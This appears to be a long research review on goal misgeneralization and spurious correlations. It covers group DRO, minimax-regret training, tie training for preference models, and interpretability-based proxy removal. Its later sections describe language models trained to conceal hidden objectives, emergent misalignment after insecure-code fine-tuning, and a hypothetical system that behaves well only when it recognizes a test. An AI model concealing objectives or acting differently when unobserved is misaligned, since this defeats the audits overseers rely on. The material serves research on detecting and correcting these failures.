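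These steps can do little when a network can memorize its training set. Once it fits every training image, the loss is near zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, but still made many mistakes.

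Sagawa and colleagues then added a penalty on large weights that was strong enough to prevent memorization. The network now had to get some training images wrong, and which ones depended on the training method. On the Waterbirds training images, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. On the test images, it was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO.

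Much of this gain comes simply from giving rare groups more influence, as in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues with groups of equal size. In a separate comparison with more tuning, sampling equally from all four groups reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to the result for group DRO. MultiNLI was again the exception. Equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training there, so weights that respond to the losses can matter too.

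For agents, the closest counterpart is minimax-regret training, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines in theory and in experiments. An agent's return in a level is its total reward there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The regret of a policy π in a level is the return it misses:

regret(π, level) = highest expected return of any policy in the level − expected return of π in the level

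Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the policy's regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret highest. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end has almost no regret when the coin is there and a lot when the coin is somewhere else. A search for high-regret levels should therefore find the levels that expose the proxy.

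The paper's theorems make this precise. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is perfect by the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible true return. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use, with all other levels giving no reason to prefer the true goal. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose that it finds a policy within ε of the best one by its own measure. Then:

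- If α is no larger than ε, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and falls more than βC short of the best true return.
- Minimax-regret training always produces a policy within ε of the best true return, whatever the later mix of levels.

For example, an agent that earns no reward in 1% of its training levels loses at most 0.01 of its average return. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best policy, it may never correct this failure. The theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail in this way, not how often it does.

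The guarantee for minimax regret follows almost directly from the definition. The theory assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero therefore has regret of at most ε in every level.

The experiments used three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy until this share reached about 10% in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1% in the dish world.

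No existing method finds the true minimax-regret policy, so the researchers tested two approximations. The first stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The second also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every version of both methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The second method worked in all three worlds with any share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when given the exact best return for each level.

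The best possible return is usually unknown outside toy environments. In the keys-and-chests game, the version with random changes did worse than ordinary training when the researchers estimated the best return from the highest the agent had achieved in a level. Chests are scarce in the game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom did well there by chance, which made the best return hard to estimate.

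Group DRO and minimax regret both replace an average over cases with a maximum, and both shift training toward cases where the model does badly. But group DRO needs a short list of labeled groups, while minimax-regret training searches for levels and doesn't need the proxy to be specified. The search can work only if training can produce a level with the cheese away from the corner and the reward is correct in that level. Even when all the levels it started from had the cheese in the corner, the method worked if its random changes could move the cheese elsewhere.

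Regret, unlike loss, leaves out the part of a shortfall that no policy could avoid. If many labels in a group are wrong, the group's loss stays high whatever the model learns, and group DRO keeps giving the group weight. The most literal translation of group DRO into reinforcement learning is training to raise the lowest return. This can still produce goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with minimizing the highest regret.

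### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

A simpler remedy is to include training examples in which the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced this further.

The agents did not need to see the coin in every part of a level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and trained one agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. In the test, the agent could find coins anywhere, including in the four-fifths where it had never seen one.

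Classifiers can also recover with few examples. Last-layer retraining corrected a Waterbirds network with 532 balanced images, but it used them after ordinary training, whereas CoinRun's unusual levels were included from the start. The fair comparison is with ordinary training on the Waterbirds training set, where 5% of the birds are on the unusual background. That training still gives a poor worst-group score, although 2% unusual levels were enough to help the CoinRun agent a great deal.

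This could mean that the two failures differ, but the amount of data is a more likely explanation. Armstrong and colleagues, who followed the same training procedure, used 100,000 CoinRun levels, so 2% is 2,000 levels, each with many frames. Waterbirds has 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, few enough for a large network to memorize. When Qiu and colleagues gave networks an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks learned the core feature despite a strong cue.

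Agents are not always as easy to correct as the one in CoinRun. The mouse in the corner task needed about five times the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. The share of such examples a system needs seems to vary at least as much between tasks as between classifiers and agents.

### Keeping two explanations open

If the cue never fails in the labeled data, there are no exceptions to give more weight to. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes training a network to find several rules that fit the data, then choosing among them. The method, DivDis, uses one network with two or more output layers, called heads, which share the same features.

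Each head learns to label the training images correctly. Training also uses unlabeled images in which the cue and the core feature sometimes conflict, such as waterbirds on land. On these images, it minimizes the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer helps to predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still depend on the same feature. Ideally, one head ends up classifying the bird and the other the background.

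To choose between the heads, someone labels a few of the images on which they disagree most and keeps the head that classifies more of them correctly. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by checking which part of an image each head depends on.

DivDis was tested on a version of Waterbirds with no unusual backgrounds in the training images. It scored 82.4% in the worst group, compared with 34.8% for a combination of two networks trained separately. Choosing the better of those two networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis with four labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

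The method scored 55.0% in the worst group on the usual version of CelebA, compared with 81.1% for an older method that used group labels for tuning. It also needs unlabeled images in which the cue fails, and its heads will not learn different rules if only one rule fits the training data well.

Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI, the company behind the HappyFaces dataset of smiling faces and printed words, tried a similar idea on CoinRun. They first trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each.

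An algorithm called ACE used these images and the earlier rewards to produce two reward functions that fitted the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each function and pick the intended function, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

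| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinarily trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The ACE agent with the chosen reward still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also had extra practice in levels of the new kind, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report results for an agent with the same practice but the wrong reward. Practice alone would hardly explain its behavior in one level, though, where it turned back for the coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. Armstrong and colleagues place ACE in the same family as DivDis, but ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how similar the two are.

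ACE's two reward functions score images, much as the heads in DivDis do. ACE therefore applied the remedy to a predictor first, then used further reinforcement learning to give the agent a new goal. This is good evidence that a remedy for classifiers can help correct agents. It is weaker evidence that the original agent had failed in the same way as a classifier, because the method replaced the agent's original goal without revealing why the agent had learned it.

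### Teaching indifference with ties

Models trained on people's preferences fall between classifiers and game-playing agents. They learn from labeled pairs, as a classifier learns from labeled images, but they learn a rule for choosing what to do. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analyzes how such a model comes to rely on misleading features and proposes tie training as a remedy.

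They study direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. In their simplified version, the model's utility for a response is a weighted total of its core and spurious features, and responses with higher utility are more likely. Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and θ the change in the model's weights since the start of training. DPO then minimizes the average over all pairs of:

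−log σ(β × θ · Δ)

Here σ converts a number into a probability, β is a constant, and θ · Δ is the weighted sum of the differences. This is logistic regression applied to differences between responses. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same method to refit a classifier's last layer.

When the differences in utility are small, one can solve for the final weights. Take one core feature and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1. The general solution then gives this weight for the spurious feature:

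θ_s = (2/β) × (m_s − c × m_c) / (1 − c²)

Here m_c is the average amount by which the preferred response exceeds the rejected one in the core feature, m_s is the same average for the spurious feature, and c is the average product of the two differences. If the spurious feature is length, it can get a weight because preferred responses are longer on average. It can also get one because length and quality are correlated across pairs, even if preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average. Moya and colleagues call the first route mean bias and the second correlation leakage.

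More data of the same kind do not help, because m_s, m_c and c are averages over the training distribution. Moya and colleagues divide the model's shortfall in later use into a part due to limited data, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow, and a part due to changed correlations, which remains.

The spurious weight is zero when m_s equals c × m_c. This would happen with unlimited data if annotators judged by the core features alone, with random errors of the standard logistic kind. The theorem therefore matters most when the spurious feature predicts the label better than the core features alone would explain, for instance because length partly sways annotators. That case is closer to the original Colored MNIST, where the colors follow the noisy labels, than to Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label.

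Tie training adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and labels one of them, chosen at random, as better. Suppose the model gives the longer response in such a pair an 80% chance of being preferred. Its loss is 0.22 when the label agrees and 1.61 when it does not, for an average of 0.92. An indifferent model has a loss of 0.69 either way, so training pushes the model towards indifference. Since the core features in the pair are equal, the model can become indifferent only by putting less weight on the spurious ones.

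The theory also estimates the size of the effect. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, v the amount by which spurious features vary within them, and t the amount by which they vary within the ties. If the variation is equal in all spurious directions, and under some further conditions, the fraction of the spurious weight that remains is at most:

a × v / (a × v + (1 − a) × t)

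If 30% of the pairs are ties and the spurious features vary five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, at most 32% of the weight on those features remains. Training still requires ordinary pairs, because ties carry no information about which core features are good.

Moya and colleagues first checked these predictions on linear models and then trained a small neural network on scrambled features. When the correlations were reversed, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, and this hardly changed as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

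They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as building age, lobby size and number of employees correlated with quality in training but did not affect it.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
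| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

A small remaining weight on the misleading features could explain why the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If those features run opposite to quality, they narrow the difference in utility between a good hotel and a bad one but rarely change which ranks higher. If they are unrelated to quality, they add noise that sometimes decides a close choice.

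A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore proposes using the ties where the model's preference is strongest, which one can find by running the model. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On another task, where the safer of two responses usually contained more emojis, the corresponding scores were 68.4% and 59.3%, so selection helped, but the model still made many mistakes.

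*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that random labels also leave the mean bias in the ordinary pairs unchanged. Its method instead labels every tie against the favored style, with a weight calculated to cancel that bias. This method requires more assumptions than random labeling and does not remove correlation leakage.

A more basic limit is that somebody has to judge whether two responses are equally good. In the comments under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader considered a judge who can tell only what looks good after careful inspection. Ties from this judge would make the model give less weight to what looks good at a glance, but could not take it beyond the judge's standard. The post's author agreed. A bird dataset avoids this problem because a tester can paste the same bird onto two backgrounds and be certain the bird has not changed.

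Moya and colleagues present their work as relevant to goal misgeneralization in future systems. In their experiments, however, the model chooses between two options at a time, and its choices do not affect the next pair. The results extend the theory of spurious correlations to models trained on preferences, but the experiments do not test an agent that takes many steps towards a wrong outcome.

### Would any varied data have helped?

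The main objection to drawing conclusions from these remedies is that more varied data help with almost any failure. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, agents learn to play nearly perfectly on all the game's levels if they train on enough of them for long enough. With too little variety, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere, which is a failure of ability. Researchers likewise promoted regret-based training as a way to make agents' abilities more robust before anyone tested it against goal misgeneralization.

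The objection is weaker when only one kind of variety works. Langosco and colleagues point out that training on levels with many different layouts and obstacles did not stop the coin agent from running past the coin, whereas moving the coin in 2% of the levels made a large difference. For the neural network trained on preferences, 64 times as many ordinary pairs helped very little, but including a moderate share of ties helped a lot. In the hotel task, ties that differed little in the misleading features raised accuracy to only 77% when the correlation was reversed, although they added as much data as the ties that raised it to 87%.

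A system that only lacked skill would probably improve with more of the same training, but one that had learned a proxy would need examples in which the proxy fails. The remedies are therefore fairly good evidence that the training data for both the coin agent and many failing classifiers do too little to separate the proxy from the intended feature.

As with the refitting results, people who think the two failures are different phenomena can accept all of this, because reweighting examples, moving the coin and adding ties would change what a system responds to whether or not it has a goal.

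Researchers could at least test how specific the remedies are by retraining copies of a coin agent that also dies often at one type of obstacle. Each copy would train on one of two equally large sets of new levels. One set would have more of that obstacle, with the coin still at the end, and the other would have the coin in random places but no extra obstacles. If each set corrected only the fault it targets, that would be strong evidence against the idea that any added variety would correct either fault. The same design would work for a bird classifier, with more species on the usual backgrounds in one set and familiar species on unusual backgrounds in the other.

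## Can a test with named groups find a proxy nobody has named?

Worst-group accuracy depends on somebody knowing which cue is misleading, as do group DRO, ties and levels with the coin moved. To calculate it for bird images, testers must first suspect that the background is misleading, then label the background of every test image and collect enough birds in unusual places. But people who build a system with a wrong goal usually did not foresee that goal, or they would have trained against it.

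Testers can't label every cue that might turn out to be a proxy. Ten yes-or-no cues and two classes of bird make 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds training set has only 4,795 images, an average of fewer than three per group. According to *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, even in standard image benchmarks the labeled groups do not fully capture the spurious correlations in the data.

Worst-group benchmarks test for proxies that someone has already named, which limits what we can learn from them about finding wrong goals. The same limit applies to tests of agents. Langosco and colleagues also had a named proxy when they tested the CoinRun agent by moving the coin away from the end of the level. Both kinds of experiment show how a system behaves when a known proxy fails, but not whether anyone would have found the proxy without knowing where to look.

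### Using mistakes to find the rare groups

Some methods search for the rare groups without group labels. Most assume that a network that relies on a cue makes its early mistakes mainly where the cue fails, before it has memorized the exceptions. Just Train Twice stops training a first network early, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Another method, GEORGE, clusters a trained network's features and treats the clusters as groups.

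Garg and colleagues calculate how well mistakes should point to the rare groups in a two-class task. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, and ε the probability that the network's answer departs from the cue. The share of mistakes that fall in the rare groups is then:

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

A network's mistakes are a good guide to the rare groups only while it relies on the cue almost completely. When the cue is right 95% of the time, the rare groups make up 5% of the data. If the network departs from the cue 2% of the time, 72% of its mistakes fall in those groups. If it departs from the cue 20% of the time, regardless of the bird, only 17% do.

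Garg and colleagues' method divides each class's examples into an easy branch, which the network classified correctly, and a hard branch, which it got wrong. It then trains a separate output for each branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, not far below the 90.7% and 89.3% listed for group DRO, which needs group labels. The method will miss a rare group whose examples are easy to learn, because the network classifies them correctly.

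The branches can also help a person name the cue. Garg and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced each branch's output. In their samples, the easy waterbird branch responded to the water and the hard branch to the bird's body. In photographs of skin lesions, the easy branch for benign cases responded to a colored marker around the lesion. A doctor who had never thought about markers could notice this from the maps. But the maps cover only five images per branch, so they serve more as illustrations than as measurements.

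For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to get named candidates directly. It expresses each candidate cue as a true-or-false rule, tests whether the rule is associated with a label on one part of the training data, and checks the result on a separate part. These tests can't determine whether a rule belongs to the task. In a toxicity detector, for example, a rule that picks out insults would pass easily, even though insults are a legitimate sign of toxicity.

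### Blurring the training photographs

Such methods rely on training mistakes, and a network that has memorized its training set makes almost none. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a test for that stage. It blurs every training image enough to remove fine detail but not the overall shapes and colors, and flags the image if the network's answer changes. The reasoning is that blurring should not change an answer based on a rule shared by thousands of images, but can easily change a memorized one.

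Kumar then retrained the network on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images from each class. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with sampling based on the true groups.

| Group | Training images flagged | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, flagged images | Test accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
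| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the improvement from using the true group labels. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from the rare groups. Kumar argues that the false flags matter little, because giving extra weight to an ordinary image does less harm than overlooking a rare one.

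The evidence comes from one training run per method, on one dataset, with one blur strength. The blur may also work for a simpler reason than memorization. It removes the details of a bill or a wing but leaves the water blue and the forest green, so a network that combines evidence from the bird and the scene will tend to switch to the answer that fits the scene. If so, the test works better for cues that survive blurring. A small watermark would not survive, and the test might then flag the ordinary images instead of the rare ones.

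### Do the labels return through tuning?

In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, Just Train Twice and three other methods need no group labels for training but use them for validation. Kumar criticizes early-stopping methods for a similar reliance, since researchers usually pick the stopping point with group-labeled images. Using group labels this way helps substantially. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by more than ten points.

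Garg and colleagues avoid this by tuning instead on the lowest validation accuracy among the groups their own method forms. Kumar's procedure has no stopping point to choose and uses no group labels at any stage. The labels are therefore not essential, at least on these datasets.

But a validation set can help even if nobody reads its group labels. On the balanced Waterbirds set, a model that relies on the background has visibly lower accuracy even on average. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* similarly objects that the validation sets used with label-free methods carry assumptions that are unrealistic in practice. Researchers also judge the finished method by its accuracy on groups that somebody has named, so they could miss another cue that nobody has named.

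Without labels, a method also needs some other way to decide which feature is the misleading one. Many treat the simpler feature as the proxy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, point out that this would fail on Colored MNIST if the task were to name the color. They assume instead that a harmful proxy is a strong feature, one that dominates the network's internal representation. Their method averages the features of each class and looks for examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. In a simple model of the data, this identifies the rare examples exactly if:

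(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

B is the strength of the cue relative to the core feature. A cue that is right 95% of the time has to be only 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, while one that is right 75% of the time has to be 1.41 times as strong.

All these methods need exceptions in the training data, and there are none if every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

### Two classifiers that always agree

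Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, calls this harder case the problem of discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. In this problem, two classifiers give the same answer to every available input, but one uses the intended feature and the other uses a proxy. They would disagree on other inputs, for which nobody has labels. The task is to tell which classifier is which.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't help here because the groups that would expose the proxy are empty. Marks distinguishes a relaxed version of the problem, which includes some unlabeled inputs where the classifiers disagree, from a hard version, which has none. HappyFaces is an example of the relaxed version because it includes unlabeled pictures of faces and conflicting words. CoinRun's original training levels, taken alone, are an example of the hard version, where the only option left is to look inside the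 classifiers.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier mainly classified gender, as its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of the test biographies and the profession in 61.9%.

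To find out what the classifier was using, they relied on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity x as a sum of a few features from a large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ...

Each v is a fixed direction in the model's activity, each f is how active that feature is on the current text, and b is a constant. Most of the f values are zero for any one text. The features tend to respond to something a person can recognize, which single neurons seldom do. The procedure then had four steps:

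1. Estimate how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person interpret each feature by reading the passages of general text that activate it most and the words that it makes more or less likely.
3. Set to zero every feature that the person considers irrelevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues removed 55 of the 67, including some that promote language associated with women.
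4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

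The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although neither the editing nor the further training used a labeled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. This setup resembles CoinRun more closely than Waterbirds does, because the cue always matched the label in training. The result also suggests that the classifier had the information needed to recognize the professions, probably from Pythia's original training on general text.

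It is less clear whether the experiment found an *unnamed* proxy. In principle, the person in step 2 needs to know only what the task is, but Marks and colleagues chose the biographies and judged the features themselves, so they knew that gender was the cue. A stronger test would use judges who had seen only the task description.

One reader objected that the general text used for interpretation surely mentions male nurses and female professors, so some of the data did separate gender from profession. Marks expects that the training biographies alone would have worked about as well, since anyone can see that a feature responds to female pronouns. He concedes that the biographies could not rule out a feature that responds to those pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that hypothesis odd.

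Gender is also easy to recognize. Marks expects the judging to fail, for example, on two classifiers for factual statements, one that identifies what is true and one that identifies what intelligent people would believe. A person will have trouble telling a feature for "true" from one for "what experts believe" by reading the examples that activate them. He is more hopeful about a system that is supposed to report whether a vault is secure but has learned to report what the cameras show, because a feature for cameras should be easier to spot.

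### Later tests of feature removal

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two larger models. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary training | Features removed | Removed, then retrained | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.1% | 43.7% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
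| Gemma-2-9B | 23.4% | 67.9% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

Removing features was much less effective on the Gemma models until the researchers also retrained the final classifier. On the smaller model, removal alone made gender almost impossible to predict from what the classifier was using, but the classifier got only 72.8% of professions right, so removing a proxy does not by itself make a classifier use the intended feature well. On the larger model, a method that filters the classifier's input through a list of concepts reached 91.5% accuracy in the worst group, slightly better than removal and retraining.

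Yin and colleagues also introduced a faster way to rank the features, which took about 107 seconds on the largest model instead of 908, excluding the time a person spends interpreting them. But they tested it by looking specifically for features related to gender, so they didn't test whether one can discover a proxy, only whether one can remove a known one.

Better autoencoders may help. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a more specialized autoencoder raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy, measured before retraining, from 76.0% to 88.5%. But this method also relied on a named proxy, because the researchers chose the features by their effect on predicting gender in the balanced biographies.

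Larger models have too many features for a person to read, so researchers have tried to automate the judging. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge. Its labels' agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even after they had adjusted its instructions on 60 hand-labeled examples. It tended to miss features that were related to the concept. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model in a similar way to clean up an image model for Waterbirds, but the instructions name the proxy by telling the language model to look for "background" or "location".

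Karvonen and colleagues also used the procedure to score autoencoders by the share of the possible accuracy improvement that removing features achieves. For the original experiment, the profession accuracies give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a version of this score unreliable. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. This is a reason not to use the score to choose between autoencoders, but it does not affect the Bias in Bios result.

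### Looking for the strongest change

Another approach searches the changes that training makes to a model's weights, without using a judge. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a failure that looks much more like a wrong goal than misclassifying a bird does. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a language model on examples of insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to the paper, every example combined the task of writing the code with the persona of someone who hides vulnerabilities on purpose. When the same code came with an educational purpose, the harmful answers did not appear.

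Their method fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds, in each weight matrix, the single pattern that accounts for most of the change. It then starts again from the original model and blocks any further change along that pattern. Let s be the strength with which the persona pushes on the weights, m the strength of the average push from the task, and r the number of roughly equal parts that the task's push consists of. The match between the pattern found and the true one, where 1 is perfect, is at least:

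1 − 2m / (s × √r) − a term that shrinks as the data grow

If the persona pushes ten times as hard as a task with 25 parts, the match is at least 0.96, ignoring the last term. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the method removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

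These results are the best evidence so far that one can find an unwanted factor even when nobody has named it and the data contain no exceptions to it. They depend on the assumption that the factor affects the model more strongly than the task does, because it is less expected under the original model. Li and colleagues similarly assume that the proxy is the stronger feature. If the assumption is wrong, the formula guarantees nothing, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone inspect the pattern and decide whether to remove it. Such a search could miss a wrong goal that fits easily with what the model already does.

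### Audits for a hidden objective

In 2025, four human teams investigated a language model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and conceal that it did so. Such a bias is a proxy in the usual sense, but the teams had no list of groups to check and had to work out what the objective was.

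Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of search into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote many different openings for the questioned model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

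Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little help, but its search differed from the one that succeeded on Bias in Bios. Marks and colleagues had a specific decision to explain and could rank features by their effect on it. The agent saw the features that were active on 50 general questions, with nothing to indicate which mattered. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned it from example conversations.

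More recently, Shenoy, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a model to behave differently, then trained one small add-on that makes all the copies state what they had learned (*Introspection Adapters*). The add-on also worked on models that had learned their behaviors through very different kinds of fine-tuning, and it gave the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark.

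These audits are closer to the task of finding an unforeseen goal than worst-group accuracy tests are. They are still easier than the real task in one respect, because the investigators know there is something to find.

### A system that recognizes the test

A bird classifier cannot detect when someone is testing it, so it gives the same answer to a photograph whether a researcher or a customer submits it. A capable system with a wrong goal might behave well because it recognizes a test, then pursue the goal when it believes nobody is checking. The models in the audits imitate only part of this behavior, because researchers trained them to keep quiet and the models did not choose it themselves.

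The feature that determines how such a system behaves would be the presence of a test. The group that would reveal the wrong goal consists of situations outside any test, so a tester cannot include it. The tester could make the test harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or look for the difference inside the system, as Marks and colleagues did with gender. But however many groups the test listed, the system could score perfectly in all of them and still have the wrong goal.
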